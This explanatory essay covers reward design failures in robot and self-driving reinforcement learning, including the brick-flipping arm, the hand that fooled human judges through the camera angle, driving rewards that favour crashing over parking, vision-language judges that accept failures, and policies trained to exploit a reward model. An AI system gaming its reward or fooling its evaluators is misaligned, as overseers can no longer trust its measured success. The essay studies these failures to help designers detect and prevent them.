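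## Reward functions that did not express what designers wanted

In the experiments on robot arms, a poor success criterion only made the score misleading. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a poor criterion also changes what the system does. Designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. If the reward function for the tool-fetching arm subtracted a point for every unwanted contact and added nothing for deliveries, training would produce an arm that never moves.

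### Two cases from 2017

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. At first they gave a reward of 1 for each time step in which the bricks were stacked, and 0 otherwise. The arm made no progress, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers then added smaller rewards for completing part of the task. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick, and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

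A robot arm could earn the reward for grasping a brick without holding it if the reward function used the height of the wrong part of the brick. In one version, the researchers used the height of the underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside, and received the reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this as its main example of behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The article suggests that the arm's reward increased with the height of the brick's underside. A co-author later corrected this in a comment on a reposted copy, explaining that the reward was fixed once the underside passed 3 cm. Balancing the upturned brick on the other one would therefore have been harder without increasing the grasping reward.

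Stacking would still have scored higher than flipping. An attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At the rates above, an arm that flipped the brick after 20 steps and then stopped would receive 0.25 × 130, or 32.5 points. One that stacked the bricks after 60 steps would receive 90 points from the remaining steps alone. But flipping is much easier to discover by accident, and an arm that has discovered it already receives a steady reward. An error in a reward for partial progress can therefore stop a robot from learning the task even when the policy its designers wanted would still score highest.

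The team ran into two other problems of this kind. One reward produced a grip that was useless for stacking. Another led the arm to keep holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With better rewards and training, their policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

A reward function learned from human judgments can also fail to express what designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one. They trained a model to predict these choices and used its output as the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object without gripping it, and the judges approved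 because it looked like a successful grasp.

The judges knew what a grasp was, but they were watching a flat image from one camera, so they judged whether the hand looked from that angle as if it was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

### Working out what a reward implies

People found both faults by watching the robot. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find some faults before training by calculating which outcomes receive more reward than others.

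Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision. A parked car scores zero, so driving scores better than parking whenever the car averages more than 100 km between collisions. A car that averages 150 km, for example, gains a net 50 points per collision. Human drivers in the US average about 490,000 km per crash, based on a rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The reward function therefore favours driving over parking at crash rates up to nearly 5,000 times the human rate. Designers would need a penalty of about 490,000 points to make driving score better than parking only when the car crashes less often than a human driver.

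A car trained with this reward function would take very bad risks to cover more ground. In one hour, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 earns an extra ten points, which is enough to offset a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a crash. The car would not necessarily crash every 100 km, because it would earn more points by crashing less.

Real rewards have more terms, so Knox and colleagues use a general procedure:

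1. Calculate the total reward for three trips: the car arrives safely, stays parked, or drives well until it crashes halfway.
2. Check that arriving scores highest and crashing lowest.
3. If so, find the success rate *p* at which driving and parking score the same on average: parked = *p* × arrived + (1 − *p*) × crashed.
4. Convert this to distance per collision: (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length. The 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash.

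The table gives their totals for four published rewards. They had to assume speeds and trip lengths where the papers did not give them.

| Driving task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first three rows, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. The reward for town streets gives one point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for damage that wrecks the car, so a wreck cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The junction reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but its break-even success rate is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 83.5%. A car that crashed on nearly one attempt in six would still score as well as one that never set off. The turn is about 20 metres long, so that crash rate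 amounts to one collision every 110 metres.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined the reward functions in ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for crashing halfway through a trip with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to crashing, although one of those was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The other two gave driving and staying parked equal totals at one collision per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. Even the stricter threshold, 1.02 km, allows about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

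Different assumptions about speed and trip length could change these figures somewhat, but not by a factor of 2,000. A stronger objection is that a realistic penalty might teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

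The calculation also does not measure how safely the trained cars drove in these studies. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until they liked the resulting behaviour. Such a reward may work only with the training algorithm and amount of practice used when it was adjusted. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a flawed reward can become more dangerous as training methods improve.

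Some rewards left out things that mattered or counted them badly. A reward for progress with no term for comfort does not discourage violent braking. A reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, time step, discounting and rules for ending an attempt, so readers could not have repeated the calculations in the other nine without writing to the researchers. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that designers of self-driving software give too little attention to the reward.

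### Potential-based shaping

Giving rewards for partial progress, such as the 0.25 for lifting the brick, is called reward shaping. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers used it, for instance to encourage a car to stay in the centre of its lane or discourage it from changing lanes. These behaviours are usually good, but a car may need to change lanes to give a pedestrian more room.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns every situation a potential, Φ, which is a rough estimate of how promising it is. Each time the robot moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives an extra payment:

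F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which the algorithm reduces the value of each later reward. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra payments add up to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

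If the brick-stacking team had still mistakenly measured the underside, but had given a potential of 0.25 to any situation where it was more than 3 cm up, the arm would have had no incentive to flip the brick. With γ = 1, it would have gained 0.25 for the flip and lost it when the attempt ended, while stacking would still have earned its full reward. A potential would also have helped with a boat that Krakovna and colleagues describe, in a racing game that rewarded hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks. Under a potential, each lap would have added no reward because it brought the boat back to where it started.

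Potential-based shaping is proven to preserve the best policy, but training may never reach that policy. A badly chosen potential can still cause a robot to get stuck and learn slowly or not at all. The method also does not correct the underlying reward, so a collision penalty that was too small remains too small. Finally, it requires designers to write down the true reward separately from the shaping. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, and none of the eight that used shaping had separated the two.

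Designers can sometimes avoid shaping. Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway through the task, at points reached by an arm that could already stack. The new arm then learned from the final reward alone, in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. But this method requires a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

### Hard constraints

Another remedy is to remove the collision penalty from the reward function and set a maximum collision rate instead. Designers then look for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit, so traveling farther cannot make up for exceeding it.

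A constraint is useful even when the prices in a reward function are carefully chosen. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose each kilometre of travel is worth $1 more than it costs. If deaths were the only harm counted, driving would score higher than parking as long as there was less than one death per 11.6 million km. The US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one per 148 million km, so a car nearly 13 times as deadly as the average would still score higher by driving. Even if the price of a death is reasonable, designers who want a car to be "at least as safe as a human driver" have to require that separately.

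Someone then has to show that the policy meets the limit. If the limit is the human crash rate, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million km of driving without a collision. The policy can drive that distance in a simulator, but the test will cover only the kinds of traffic the simulator's designers thought to include.

Engineers can also enforce a constraint while the machine is running, with a separate program that overrides the policy. For example, the program might brake whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. This override depends on the sensors rather than the reward, just as the naval robots could stay within a constraint only if they detected that they were about to break it. Both kinds of constraint cover only the harms that someone has listed. Designers also still need a good reward to make the car useful, because a parked car satisfies any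 limit on collisions.

### Learning from people's choices

Some tasks are easier to judge than to describe. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip. The robot succeeded, but less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 human choices between video clips. Those choices took a person less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues used the same method for Atari games and simulated walking, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

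The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which RoboArena used to rank policies, but replaces each policy's ability score with the total reward of each clip. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the choices people made.

*B-Pref* (2021) explains that this assumes judges' choices vary at random around their real preferences, and that the inferred reward can be poor if the judges are consistently biased or irrational. The gripper's judges were consistently wrong about depth. More judges at the same camera angle would have made the same mistake, so the remedy was to give the judges better evidence.

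Choices between clips are also a poor way to learn how bad a rare disaster is. Everyone prefers a clip of ordinary driving to a clip of a crash. A gap of five points already gives that choice a probability of 99.3%, so widening the gap to the hundreds of thousands of points that the earlier example needed would barely improve the model's predictions. To teach the model the right trade-off, designers would have to ask people about risk directly, for example whether they would accept one crash per 100 km in return for the use of the car.

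Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to check a learned reward function when nobody knows the true one. Designers can still calculate the total reward it gives to a parked car and to a crash, and reject it if the crash scores higher.

### Rewards that language models write

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward as program code for each task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, list Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards among the systems that do this. An engineer can read the code, run the parked-car comparison on it and correct a wrong reference point. Generating the code saves labour, but the result is the same kind of formula that people write by hand and can contain the same mistakes. Without information about the simulator's coordinates, a language model could easily choose the underside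 of the brick.

### Vision models as judges of success

In 2026 many robotics researchers replace the reward formula with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They give the model a recording of each attempt and use its assessment as the reward, or to select which attempts another robot should learn from.

Models often misjudge whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises.

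All 30 attempts in one source are failures, so every attempt a model accepts is a false success. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Failures accepted as successes | Balanced accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 27% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.69 |
| RoboReward-8B | 100% | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0% | 0.51 |

With 30 attempts, Gemini's true rate of accepting failures could be from about 42% to 75%. In a second run under different settings, it accepted 43% of failures. In any case, a judge that accepts around half of all failures would be a very poor source of rewards for kitchen tasks like these.

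RoboFAC-7B accepted none of the failures because it classified nearly everything as a failure, including 28 of 30 real successes in another source. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures. All five models trained specifically to detect failure did worse overall than the general models they were based on.

The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model exceeded 0.60 on one set of assembly tasks. The visible evidence of contact may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the important area made a real but small improvement, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty, but Gemma wrote in its reasoning that the apple was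 clearly visible in the bowl.

False successes reward the wrong behaviour during training, while false failures weaken the reward for the right behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that should have put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

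*VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failures, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This cut false successes sharply. However, a stricter threshold will usually reject more real successes too, and the plain question had already missed 7 out of 22 real successes.

### Progress, setbacks and hidden views

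Judging a robot only at the end of a long task gives it little help, so some models score its progress throughout. Liang and colleagues tested 27 ways of producing such scores on 1,117 videos of real robots. In at least three quarters of cases, the best methods gave the highest final score to the attempt that got furthest through the task, compared with fewer than half by chance. A designer who only wants to pick out good recordings could reasonably use them.

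They were much worse at detecting setbacks. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it detected 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and only a third of the losses it reported were real. When it was given the images in sequence, it detected only 24% of these moments, but about three quarters of the losses it reported were real. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted nine of the scores for this video, and only five went down when the shelf fell.

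Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, because the robot reaches, grips, carries and releases it just as it would in a successful run. A robot can also cause harm while appearing to make progress. *Position* (2026), which compares reward models with human rankings of real robot runs, gives the example of a robot that moves an object towards its goal but topples a bowl.

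The gripper's trick would probably still work on many of these models. When the camera did not show the task at all, most of the models that compared pairs of images still indicated progress, and none could indicate that the view was inadequate. Models designed to take several views did better with three cameras, one of them obstructed, than with a single clear view. Adding cameras is the same kind of remedy as the white lines of 2017, and it fails if the important contact is hidden from every camera.

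### Training against an imperfect judge

A reward model that is accurate enough on ordinary recordings can still train a robot to do the wrong thing, because training changes the behaviour the model has to score. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers used a reward model called Robometer to further train a robot policy that could sometimes open a drawer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of success as the reward, only the success rate rose. They saw the same effect with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

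Training can make the robot open the wrong drawer more often even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed and score 0.9, 10% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and 60% achieve nothing and score 0.1. The average score is 0.4. Training makes above-average behaviour more common, so the robot opens both drawers more often. The wrong-drawer rate would start to fall only after the average passes 0.7, and training may end before then.

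This explanation also gives designers a test they can run before training. They record the untrained policy's attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores well above the rest. The researchers used the test on a stacking task to predict which of three object arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong object from 20% to 69%, with no such rise in the other two. The test reveals only failures the untrained policy already produces, so it would miss a trick the robot discovers later in training, as the arm may have done with the brick.

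Even a correct reward does not guarantee the right behaviour. DeepMind (2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert always took the correct route, so the agent earned its rewards by following the expert. A tester looking only at the training scores would have thought the agent had learned the order. The tester would have to remove the expert or send it the wrong way to find out that the agent had learned to follow.
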